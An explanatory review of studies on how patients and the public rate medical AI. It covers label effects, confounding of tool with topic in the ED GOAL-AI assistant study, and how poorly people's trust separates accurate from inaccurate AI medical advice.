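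The label also affects how people rate medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people received the same advice, attributed to a physician, to AI or to both. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to AI, even alongside a physician. Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect for emotional support, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*. In their nine studies with 6,282 people, identical AI-written replies seemed more empathetic when people thought a human had written them.

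In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was labeled as coming from a nurse rather than AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more.

Patients often predict that they won't react this way. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some said it might improve. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, because the focus groups were thinking of doctors they knew, some for years, while the advertisements showed strangers about whom people knew almost nothing else. People are also poor judges of how a label will affect them, so the randomised comparisons are stronger evidence.

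Researchers who hide the source of a text should not treat raters' guesses about it as equivalent to assigned labels. The mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* could not tell AI-written advice from an expert's, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Their belief may have raised the ratings, or they may have liked a text first and then concluded that an expert must have written it. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning the labels at random.

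Whether to hide the source depends on the purpose of the study. Researchers should conceal who wrote each text if they want to find out whether a chatbot writes as clearly as a nurse, but disclose it if they want to find out how patients will respond to the chatbot in a clinic that tells them about it.

### Rating AI that people have only imagined

Most research on patients' acceptance of AI concerns tools they have never used. *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a 2026 review by Shi, Huang and colleagues, covers 61 studies. Judging by the aims listed in the review, only about ten concerned a tool the patients had used or tried, such as a symptom checker or a robot that helps stroke patients walk. The others mostly explored views on AI in fields such as radiology, dentistry or skin cancer screening.

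The review found that acceptance depended mainly on how useful patients expected AI to be and how much effort they expected it to take. It helps a hospital to know these expectations before introducing a tool, because they influence who will agree to try it. But two people who answer a question about "AI in diagnosis" may be picturing different products. Shi and colleagues did not calculate an average level of acceptance, because the studies differed too much in their designs, questions and uses of AI.

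People's opinions of AI in general can differ sharply from their opinions of its output. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 Australians, of whom only 16.4% reported high or very high trust in healthcare AI. Nearly 63% worried that AI tools could make errors that put their health at risk. The same people then compared two summaries of a medical consultation, one by a general practitioner and one by OpenAI's GPT-4, without knowing which was which. About 71% preferred to receive the AI's summary, and 62% found it more empathetic or patient-centred.

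Participants explained their choice of summary mainly by tone and conciseness, and someone can like how an AI writes and still doubt that it is accurate. Their preference therefore doesn't show that their survey answers were mistaken, or that the preference is what they really think. The comparison also used only one pair of summaries of a short excerpt. The participants were unusually well educated, and about half used AI outside healthcare every day, so a more typical group might have responded differently to both the survey and the comparison.

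The difference between a survey's result and a pilot's doesn't measure how much experience improves opinions. In the DR. INFO pilot, doctors agreed in 87.8% of diary entries that the tool had saved time. In the Australian survey, 16.4% of people had high trust in healthcare AI. These figures come from different people answering different questions, and the doctors in the pilot had volunteered to use the product.

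A better design is to ask the same people the same questions before and after they use a tool, as in the Boston study of Google's AMIE chatbot. But everyone in that comparison had already agreed to talk to an AI, so the most sceptical patients are probably missing from both sets of answers.

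## When the topic, not the tool, moves the rating

Only 65.5% of patients gave the voice assistant ED GOAL-AI the top rating for ease of conversation. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of talking about the end of life, rather than the interface, may explain this. They could be right, but their study had only one arm, so we can't tell from it whether the topic or the assistant was the cause. Redesigning the assistant won't help much if the cause is the topic, but if it is the assistant, they need to find out what patients struggled with.

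### Why one topic is not enough

A simple model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = starting level + tool + topic + rater + error

The starting level is the average across all tools, topics and raters, and each of the other terms raises or lowers it. Suppose the starting level for ease is 4.5. An assistant that sometimes interrupts lowers the rating by 0.1, a conversation about dying lowers it by 0.4, a generous patient raises it by 0.3, and a noisy corridor, which counts as error, lowers it by 0.3, giving 4.0. The model ignores ceiling effects, which ordinal models handle better, but it is enough to show how the topic can change a rating more than the tool does.

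Averaging over many patients nearly cancels the rater and error terms, because generous patients offset harsh ones. It doesn't cancel the tool and topic terms in a single-arm study on one topic, because they are the same for every patient. Suppose the average rating for ease is 0.3 below the starting level. The topic may have lowered it by the full 0.3, or the tool may have. Or a good tool may have raised it by 0.2 while a hard topic lowered it by 0.5. All three explanations predict the same ratings. Ten times as many patients would give a more precise estimate of the 0.3 but no information on how to divide it between tool and topic.

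Only six patients in the study did not finish the conversation, so at least 13 of the 19 who rated ease below the maximum had finished it. Unfinished conversations therefore can't explain most of the lower ratings.

Rahman and colleagues could also compare the first 23 patients with the 32 who came after the repair, since both groups discussed the same subject with slightly different versions of the assistant. And they could compare the 20 patients who qualified through serious illness with the 35 who qualified by age, for whom death is probably less immediate. Lower ease ratings among the seriously ill would support the topic explanation, although breathless or exhausted patients might find any voice assistant harder to use. The paper doesn't report ease ratings for any of these groups.

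### A better tool with a lower average

Differences in topic can also make the better of two tools look worse. In this invented example, patients rate tool B higher than tool A on both easy and hard topics.

| | Rating on easy topics | Rating on hard topics | Share of easy topics | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 4.6 | 3.6 | 80% | 4.40 |
| Tool B | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20% | 3.98 |

Tool A's average is 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 4.40, and tool B's is 0.2 × 4.7 + 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.98, even though B rates higher on both topics. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With tool A's mix of topics, tool B would average 4.52. So B gains 0.12 from its higher ratings on each topic and loses 0.54 from having more of the harder conversations, which leaves it 0.42 behind.

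A smaller difference in the mix of topics could also put A ahead. If half of B's conversations were easy, B would average 4.25, and A would average more if over 65% of its conversations were easy.

A hospital could easily create such a difference by using one tool to renew prescriptions and another on a cancer ward. If it then kept only the tool with the higher average, its sickest patients would get the worse tool. A change in topics can also make a single tool seem to get worse over time. Tool A's average would fall from 4.40 to 3.80 if its share of easy topics fell from 80% to 20%, even if nobody changed the software. Publishing a separate average for each kind of topic prevents both mistakes.

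### Severity and stigma in a UK survey

The example assumes that hard topics lower the ratings of both tools by about a point. In a real survey, severe conditions lowered ratings for chatbots but raised them for doctors. Miles, West and Nadarzynski (2021), in *Health chatbots acceptability moderated by perceived stigma and severity*, asked 237 people in the UK to imagine having each of 12 health problems, such as head lice or coughing up blood. The researchers classed each problem as mild or severe, and as more or less stigmatised. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use a general practitioner (GP), a chatbot or a combination of the two for a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation.

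| Health problem | GP | GP and chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, less stigmatised | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.52 |
| Mild, more stigmatised | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.44 |
| Severe, less stigmatised | 4.65 | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| Severe, more stigmatised | 4.20 | 3.44 | 2.85 |

For mild problems, people were about equally willing to use a chatbot or a GP. For severe problems, willingness to use a chatbot fell from 3.48 to 2.68, and willingness to see a GP rose from 3.51 to 4.42. A developer who asked only about problems like head lice could report that patients accept chatbots as readily as doctors, but would find that patients prefer doctors if the questions were about problems like coughing up blood.

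The simple sum is also incomplete, because severity lowered the chatbot's rating by 0.80 and raised the GP's by 0.91, so no single topic effect can be subtracted from both. The model needs an interaction, an extra term for each combination of tool and topic. This matters for ED GOAL-AI because an assistant could be easy to talk to about most things but not about dying. ED GOAL-AI is only for talking about dying, so that would be a fault in the assistant, even though it appears only with a difficult subject.

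Stigma had a smaller effect. Among severe problems, it raised the chatbot's rating by 0.34 and lowered the GP's by 0.45, perhaps because people would rather not describe an embarrassing problem face to face. Among mild problems it made hardly any difference. For stigmatised conditions overall, the GP scored 3.85 and the chatbot 3.14. The chatbot scored higher only for mild, less stigmatised problems, by 0.01. These figures contradict a press release in which the University of Westminster, where one of the researchers worked, said that patients were more inclined to discuss highly stigmatising conditions with a chatbot than with a GP.

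Another experiment, *Chatbots for embarrassing and stigmatizing conditions* (2023), treated embarrassment and stigma as separate factors and concluded that chatbots might have a role in addressing embarrassing sexual symptoms. "Sensitive topics" may therefore be too broad a category to predict ratings.

The UK survey measured willingness to use chatbots, not experience of using them. It dates from 2019, before chatbots based on large language models were common, and most participants knew nothing about chatbots until the researchers showed them a video. Low ratings for severe problems may also have reflected good judgment, since someone who is coughing up blood should see a doctor.

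Ratings also vary between topics when people have seen a tool's output. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 people compared original medical notes with AI-written explanations in five scenarios. On a 5-point scale where higher numbers meant a preference for the AI's version, averages ranged from 3.41 for a teenager's chronic migraine to 4.30 for an adult's symptoms after COVID-19. The people and the tool were the same in every scenario, so neither can explain the gap. But the scenarios differed in the intended reader as well as the illness, so participants may have liked explanations written for teenagers and children less.

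### Two studies in which the topic mattered less

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found no sign that people object more to AI when the subject is serious. They used three invented patient messages to a clinic, about a routine refill, a side effect, and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote one reply to each message, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked for accuracy. Replies were labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by AI, or left unlabelled, and some of the labels were false.

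Cavalier and colleagues tested 18 combinations of topic, author and label. Over three weeks, participants received each topic once, in random order, with randomly assigned authors and labels, and 1,455 responded. Respondents were more satisfied with AI-written replies by 0.30 points out of 5, regardless of how serious the message was. They were less satisfied by 0.13 points when the label named AI instead of a human. The researchers had expected people to mind the AI label less for a refill than for a possible cancer, but the difference between topics was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

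These findings concern the gap in satisfaction between AI and human replies. Serious messages could lower satisfaction with both equally without changing that gap. The experiment also used only one message for each level of seriousness, so it can't separate the effect of a possible cancer from the effect of how that message and its replies were written.

The contrast with the UK survey may come from what people were rating. A patient who uses a chatbot instead of a GP has no doctor to help with a frightening symptom, while an AI-written reply to a clinic message still comes from a clinic with doctors. The participants also differed. Anand Chowdhury, one of the researchers, pointed out in Healio's *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that those in the message study had volunteered for a patient advisory board. He also said that attitudes to AI would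 probably change over time.

The other study compared four conversations that were all difficult. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot*, Müller, Lemberg and colleagues (2026) had medical students in Berlin practise on a chatbot that played a patient, and 160 students rated it afterwards.

| Conversation | Students | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Ease of use (1 to 5) |
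|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a diabetes treatment | 38 | 4.03 | 4.46 |
| Encouraging changes in lifestyle | 36 | 4.01 | 4.42 |
| Taking a sexual history | 35 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Telling a patient he has lung cancer | 51 | 4.08 | 4.65 |

The ratings did not differ significantly between the four conversations, and students found the chatbot about as easy to use for breaking bad news as for discussing diabetes. This does not rule out the topic explanation for ED GOAL-AI, because the researchers assigned topics by semester, not at random. Students in their second or third semester discussed diabetes, and those in their ninth or later broke the bad news. Before the chat, the more advanced group felt better prepared for its topic, at 6.88 out of 10 compared with 4.64. If, for example, bad news lowered ease by 0.3 points and experience raised it by 0.3, the ratings would be equal.

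The ease ratings were also close to the maximum, and the groups were small. Compared with diabetes, bad news could have lowered ease by about 0.2 points or raised it by about 0.6. The students were also rehearsing someone else's bad news, while the patients in the emergency department were discussing their own deaths.

The wording of the questions may matter most. Müller and colleagues took their questions about ease from the Technology Acceptance Model, which is about operating a system. Rahman and colleagues asked how easy the conversation was. A student can find it easy to type to a chatbot but painful to have the conversation, so the topic should affect ratings of operating the tool less than ratings of the conversation.

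### The same conversation with a human

If the subject makes these conversations hard, it should also make them hard with a nurse or doctor, but most patients in studies of human-led versions report being comfortable. Ouchi and colleagues (2019) interviewed 23 seriously ill patients after a talk led by an emergency clinician, and 17 were positive about it. Eight credited the clinician's gentle and comforting approach, and one said the talk was easy, "like talking to a friend". Patients whom Pajka and colleagues contacted some weeks after a similar talk also called it "good" or "easy".

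Social workers have led such conversations too. According to Mass General's *Social Worker–led Serious Illness Conversations Feasible in the ED*, 38 of the 43 patients who had one completed a questionnaire the next day. In the results, 77% appreciated questions about their goals, 72% appreciated questions about their fears and worries, and 81% liked how the social worker set up the conversation.

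In *Feasibility and Acceptability of Facilitated Advance Care Planning in Outpatient Clinics*, all seven patients who planned their care with a nurse said they felt comfortable throughout. Patients in *Advance care planning with patients on hemodialysis* rated their comfort at 1.54 on average, on a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 4 (very uncomfortable), although some participants reported distress.

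These results weaken the idea that hardly anyone could find such a conversation easy. They don't show that patients would rate a nurse above ED GOAL-AI, because none of these studies used the same question about ease. The conversations also differed in length and setting. The nurses in the 2023 study by Ouchi and colleagues typically took 27 minutes, mostly by video with patients who had gone home, while ED GOAL-AI took about five minutes in a busy emergency department. Patients may also be more reluctant to criticise a nurse than a machine.

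A proper comparison would randomly assign similar patients to a nurse or the assistant, with the same five questions and about the same amount of time. The topic would be the more likely explanation if 65% of the nurse's patients also gave ease the top rating, and the assistant would be the more likely explanation if 85% did. With about 75 patients in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting that 20-point difference.

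### Feeling heard by a doctor and by the assistant

The ED GOAL-AI study included one comparison with humans. Patients rated how well they felt heard and understood about what mattered in their care, giving their doctors an average of 4.49 out of 5 and the assistant 4.25. The p-value was 0.129, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if there were no real difference. The paper's abstract describes the ratings as "comparable to clinicians".

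The lack of a significant difference does not show that the assistant's and the doctors' ratings are equivalent. If all 55 patients gave both ratings and the researchers used an ordinary paired test, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 points in the assistant's favor to 0.55 in the doctors' favor. Half a point is a lot on a scale where both averages are above 4.

To show equivalence, researchers decide in advance on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check whether the plausible range stays within that limit. With a limit of 0.3 points, this study would not show equivalence. Even if patients felt equally heard by both, a study would need about 130 patients for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

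The two ratings also concern different encounters. Patients rated the assistant just after a five-minute conversation, but rated their doctors from memory, perhaps of years of appointments about blood pressure and knee pain. Many had probably never discussed the end of life with their doctor, so the comparison mixes the difference between a doctor and an assistant with a difference in topic.

Earlier studies of the nurse-led talks show how much the topic matters. They used a similar question, but it was specifically about the care patients would want if they got sicker.

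| Study | Who held the conversation | Patients' own doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, 55 patients | Assistant: average 4.25 | Average 4.49 |
| Ouchi and colleagues (2023), 26 patients | Nurse: average 4.50; 62% felt completely heard | Average 2.62; 15% felt completely heard |
| *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, 70 patients | Nurse: 76% felt completely heard | 43% felt completely heard |

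The averages for the 26 patients come from the published counts. Their doctors scored nearly two points lower than the doctors in the ED GOAL-AI study, and ten of the 26 patients felt "not at all" heard by those doctors. The doctors in the randomised trial probably scored lower too. If 43% of patients chose 5 and the rest chose 4, the average would be 4.43, and any lower ratings would reduce it.

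Patients in these studies probably gave lower ratings because the question was about a subject their doctors had rarely raised, not because the doctors were much worse. The patients also differed. Everyone in the nurse-led studies had a serious illness, while most of the ED GOAL-AI patients qualified by age.

Nurses are a more suitable comparison for the assistant because they held the same kind of conversation. The assistant scored 4.25 and the nurses 4.50, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few patients. The nurses also scored far above the patients' own doctors, so whether the assistant is "comparable to clinicians" depends heavily on which clinicians and which question.

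### Designs that separate the tool from the topic

Comparing the assistant with a nurse on one topic shows how the two differ on that topic. To find out how much the topic contributes, researchers also need to vary it. They could randomly assign patients to the assistant or a nurse, and to a conversation about the end of life or about the medicines they take at home. Suppose the average ease ratings were these:

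| | Medicines at home | End of life | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Assistant | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

The nurse's rating drops by 0.2 points when the subject is the end of life, so it is reasonable to attribute about that much of the assistant's drop to the subject. The other 0.3 comes from something the assistant does badly when the subject is hard. This design needs a large sample, because detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall difference of the same size between the assistant and the nurse.

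Researchers can't assign illnesses at random, and some patients need the harder conversation. A simpler option is to have each patient rate ease after every question. ED GOAL-AI first asks what a good day looks like and ends by asking what would matter most if time became short, so the subject gets harder while the patient and the assistant stay the same. Patients may also tire, but tiredness alone would not easily explain a sharp drop in ratings at the last question.

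When each person rates several conversations, a mixed model can estimate separate effects for tools, topics and raters. Cavalier and colleagues used one because most participants could rate up to three replies, and three high ratings from someone who rates everything highly would otherwise be treated as independent. In the example of tools A and B, a model with an interaction between tool and topic would recover B's lead of 0.1 on easy topics and 0.2 on hard ones, but only because both tools had handled both kinds of topic. If A had handled only easy topics and B only hard ones, the data would be ratings of 4.6 for A and 3.8 for B, and no model could determine how much of the gap was due to the tools.

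Researchers also have to classify topics without looking at how the conversation went. If they counted a topic as hard whenever the patient cried, they might include patients who cried because the assistant said something hurtful, and adjusting for difficulty would then hide the harm it caused. It is safer to classify the topic before the conversation starts, as Miles and colleagues did with their 12 health problems.

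Asking separate questions about the subject and the tool takes almost no extra effort, and patients seem able to tell the two apart. In *A mixed method feasibility study of a patient- and family-centred advance care planning programme for people with advanced cancer*, participants reported more distress, but all of them believed the programme should be available. A single question about whether the experience was pleasant would not have revealed that support.

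A survey that asks "How easy was it to talk to the assistant?" after the conversation could add one question before it, "How hard is this subject for you to talk about?" Some patients will still rate the assistant lower because the subject is hard, so the added question can't replace random assignment. But if low ease ratings came mainly from patients who had already called the subject hard, Rahman and colleagues would have some evidence for their explanation.

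## Do patients and the public rate wrong advice lower?

In a direct test, members of the public rated doubtful or wrong AI answers to medical questions only slightly less trustworthy than accurate ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers that physicians considered accurate averaged 4.26, and answers they considered doubtful or wrong averaged 4.06. This small difference suggests that hospitals cannot rely on such ratings to warn them of wrong advice. In experiments that recorded decisions as well as opinions, many people followed wrong AI advice, particularly when it came with a fluent explanation.

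### Accurate and inaccurate answers to 150 questions

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), and their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes the method and results. They took 150 questions and the doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where patients ask doctors questions. Then they had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions.

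Four physicians judged each AI answer. They chose "yes" (3 points) if everything in it was accurate, "maybe" (2 points) if some of it was debatable or depended on the situation, and "no" (1 point) if it contained an error. An answer's total could therefore range from 4 to 12. The researchers classed totals of 10 or more as high accuracy (56% of answers) and the rest as low accuracy (44%).

The "low accuracy" label therefore covers more than wrong answers. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scores 9, although no physician found an error in it. The physicians also knew they were judging AI, and physicians in this study rated AI answers more harshly when they knew the source, so some of the low-accuracy answers may have been acceptable.

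The 44% figure is out of date because GPT-3 is long obsolete. But newer models still make some mistakes, and whether people notice a mistake doesn't depend on how common mistakes are.

Shekar and colleagues recruited 100 members of the public for each of three experiments, and 294 of the 300 passed the checks. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer drawn from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

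In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Yet their confidence in their guesses averaged nearly 4 out of 5, and it was about as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without being told the source.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
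|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers slightly less than the high-accuracy ones, and were slightly more inclined to look for more information or see a doctor after reading them. Every difference between the two was in the sensible direction, but none was statistically significant.

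That doesn't prove people can't tell good answers from bad, because with a sample this size, the true gap in trust could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly half a point. The gap is less worrying than the fact that people judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid and were at least as willing to follow them as to follow the doctors' answers. But they were only imagining themselves as the patient. Someone with real symptoms might read more carefully, or might be more eager to believe a reassuring answer.

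The high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers also responded to different questions, so the topic could have affected the ratings. Perhaps GPT-3 did worse on questions that were harder for readers to judge. Showing some people a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question would remove this problem.

Clarity may have influenced people more than accuracy did. They rated their understanding of the answers at 3.97 for doctors, 4.48 for low-accuracy AI and 4.58 for high-accuracy AI, the same order as for trust. Some doctors had typed hastily and left mistakes in their answers. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual treatment is a tube that drains air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was not guaranteed, which a reader who saw only that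 reply would have little reason to doubt.

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned people to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. Trust in the high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.55 with the "doctor" label and 4.10 with the "AI" label. This difference was more than twice as large as the one accuracy made in the second experiment. The label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers. People may have sensed that something was wrong with those answers, but finding a significant effect for only one set is weak evidence that the label affected the two sets differently.

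### Calculating calibration

The simplest measure of calibration is a subtraction:

calibration gap = average trust when the tool is right − average trust when it is wrong

On a 5-point scale, people rated their trust in GPT-3's answers at 4.26 when the advice was right and 4.06 when it was wrong, a gap of 0.20. They rated their willingness to follow the advice at 4.00 when it was right and 3.85 when it was wrong, a gap of 0.15. The largest possible gap is 4. A gap of zero means people trust wrong advice as much as right advice, and a negative gap means they trust it more.

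Two tools can have the same average trust but very different gaps between trust in correct advice and trust in wrong advice. In this invented example, two chatbots each advise 100 patients, correctly in 80 cases and wrongly in 20. Every patient rates their trust as either 3 or 5, and only those who choose 5 follow the advice.

| | Right advice rated 5 | Wrong advice rated 5 | Average when right | Average when wrong | Calibration gap | Average overall |
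|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Chatbot B | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Two of chatbot A's patients follow wrong advice, compared with ten of chatbot B's. But each chatbot gets 50 fives and 50 threes, so even a paper that published the full counts would not show the difference. To find it, researchers have to establish which advice was right and then match each rating to it.

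A ceiling effect shrinks the gap between the average ratings for right and wrong advice, as it does any difference between averages. The gap also doesn't show how much people trust the advice overall. If right advice averages 4.8 and wrong advice 3.8, people might follow most of the wrong advice. If the averages are 2.8 and 1.8, the gap is the same, but people might ignore most of the right advice. Researchers should therefore publish both averages as well as the difference.

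A more practical difficulty is getting enough wrong advice for the calculation. If a chatbot makes a mistake with one patient in 20, a pilot with 55 patients will contain about three mistakes, too few for a useful average. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases where they already know the AI is wrong.

### Skin images with two errors in twelve

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study decisions. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Participants judged every photograph with and without an AI's prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant.

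The AI's help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. That average combines a gain when the AI was right with a larger loss when it was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned what people saw besides the prediction, and this affected the sizes of the gain and the loss.

| What people saw with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change over all 12 images |
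|---|---|---|---|
| Only how confident the AI was | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| A heat map of the areas it used | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| An explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best result overall but the worst when the AI was wrong. The overall figure looks good because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong (10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7). If people's reactions stayed the same, an AI with written explanations would raise lay accuracy as long as it was right more than about 61% of the time. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and missing a melanoma is far worse than mistaking a mole for one. Most of the improvement came from people recognising moles correctly.

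The explanations misled people because the language model wrote reasons for whatever the AI had predicted. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the language model wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical, so a lay reader looking at the photograph could feel that it supported the diagnosis. Xu says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department, that fluency can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct".

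The participants seem to have given little thought to the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists considered poor still led to better decisions than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar photographs. Experienced primary care physicians, who had a harder task, mostly resisted the AI's errors.

Xu and colleagues write that the public "trusted" the written explanations more, but they inferred this from people's decisions, so the finding is about reliance. Unlike the behavioural test of the TAIGHA questionnaire, this experiment separates good reliance from bad. Participants also filled in the Jian trust survey, but only after seeing all 12 photographs, with ten right predictions and two wrong ones. A single score therefore could not show whether they had trusted the right predictions more.

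People rated their confidence in each decision. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the match between people's confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. Asking patients how sure they are is therefore unlikely to identify those an AI has misled.

### Picking from a chatbot's suggestions

People who chat with a language model have to find the right suggestion among several. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each person read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having it. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought might be the cause. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command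 R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without the models, and chose the right course of action no more often than that group.

Much of the loss occurred because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, less than five percentage points better than picking from the suggestions at random.

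All three models are now old, and better ones would make more correct suggestions. That would help people even if they were no better at choosing among the suggestions, but it would not make their ratings a better guide to the remaining errors.

Patients also lack information that would reveal some errors. In this study, two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. One received the model's correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Resting in the dark is familiar advice for a headache, and the second person never saw the first person's reply. Researchers need to compare the answers given to similar patients, because questionnaires for individual patients cannot replace that comparison.

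### What people call important and what satisfies them

Most people say that accuracy matters to them. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, 2026) tested whether accuracy also drives their satisfaction. In the study, 191 American adults who were the main caregiver of a child first rated how important eight qualities were in a chatbot's answer. They could give the same rating to no more than three qualities, so they couldn't call everything very important.

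The caregivers then read GPT-4o's answers to questions about common childhood infections. Each person rated six answers on the same eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, giving 1,146 evaluations. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the odds of higher satisfaction changed with each extra point on a quality, with the other seven ratings held constant. A value of 1 means no relationship.

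| Quality | Importance before reading | Odds of higher satisfaction per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (not significant) |

Over 80% of caregivers had said accuracy and credibility were important, yet usefulness and thoroughness were more closely related to satisfaction. If one answer seems a point more useful than another but a point less accurate, the odds of higher satisfaction are about 1.4 times as high for the more useful one (2.53 ÷ 1.81). The estimates are uncertain enough that the order of neighbouring qualities in the table could be wrong. Still, an answer's style, which few people considered a priority, predicted satisfaction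 about as well as its accuracy did.

"Accuracy" here means how correct the answer seemed to the caregiver. A parent who believed a wrong answer would rate it as highly accurate and be satisfied with it. The study therefore can't show whether satisfaction fell when the answers were actually wrong. Huang removed potential harm and agreement with medical guidelines from the list of qualities because judging them requires medical expertise. That was sensible for a survey of parents, but it means no combination of these ratings could measure safety.

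The ratings were also high, with a median of 4 out of 5 for every quality. If nearly all the answers were accurate, caregivers had few inaccurate ones to rate, so accuracy may matter more to them than these figures suggest.

In their comments, caregivers most often praised answers for getting straight to the point and most often complained that they were too long. Shorter answers would probably please many parents, but if a developer also cut the warning signs of a serious infection, satisfaction might rise while safety fell. Disclaimers pose a similar problem, because caregivers welcomed them on questions about a dose or a worrying symptom but found them patronising on simple questions.

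### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Developers could try to improve calibration by warning people about an AI's limitations. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each saw 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. One group learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, both, or no examples. For each prediction, everyone rated their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

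The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance. Trust averaged 70 and estimated accuracy 72, both close to the percentage of correct predictions that people had seen. Ventura and colleagues suspect that this match may be a coincidence. Even a perfect match would not show that people trust wrong predictions less. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person rates every prediction at 70, the distance is zero, but the person rates right and wrong predictions the same, so their trust would give no protection against any particular error.

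The warning about limitations was the only introduction that reliably affected calibration, but only for ratings of individual predictions. It had no clear effect on answers to a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 predictions, which is unsurprising because participants never found out which predictions were right. Patients, too, often find out only weeks later or not at all.

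The set of 15 cases that a person saw accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust ratings. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance, which Ventura and colleagues take as a sign that people noticed differences in the AI's quality. The 6% figure is better evidence of how much people noticed. The AI did better on some sets than on others, so the distance would vary between sets even if everyone rated every prediction at 70.

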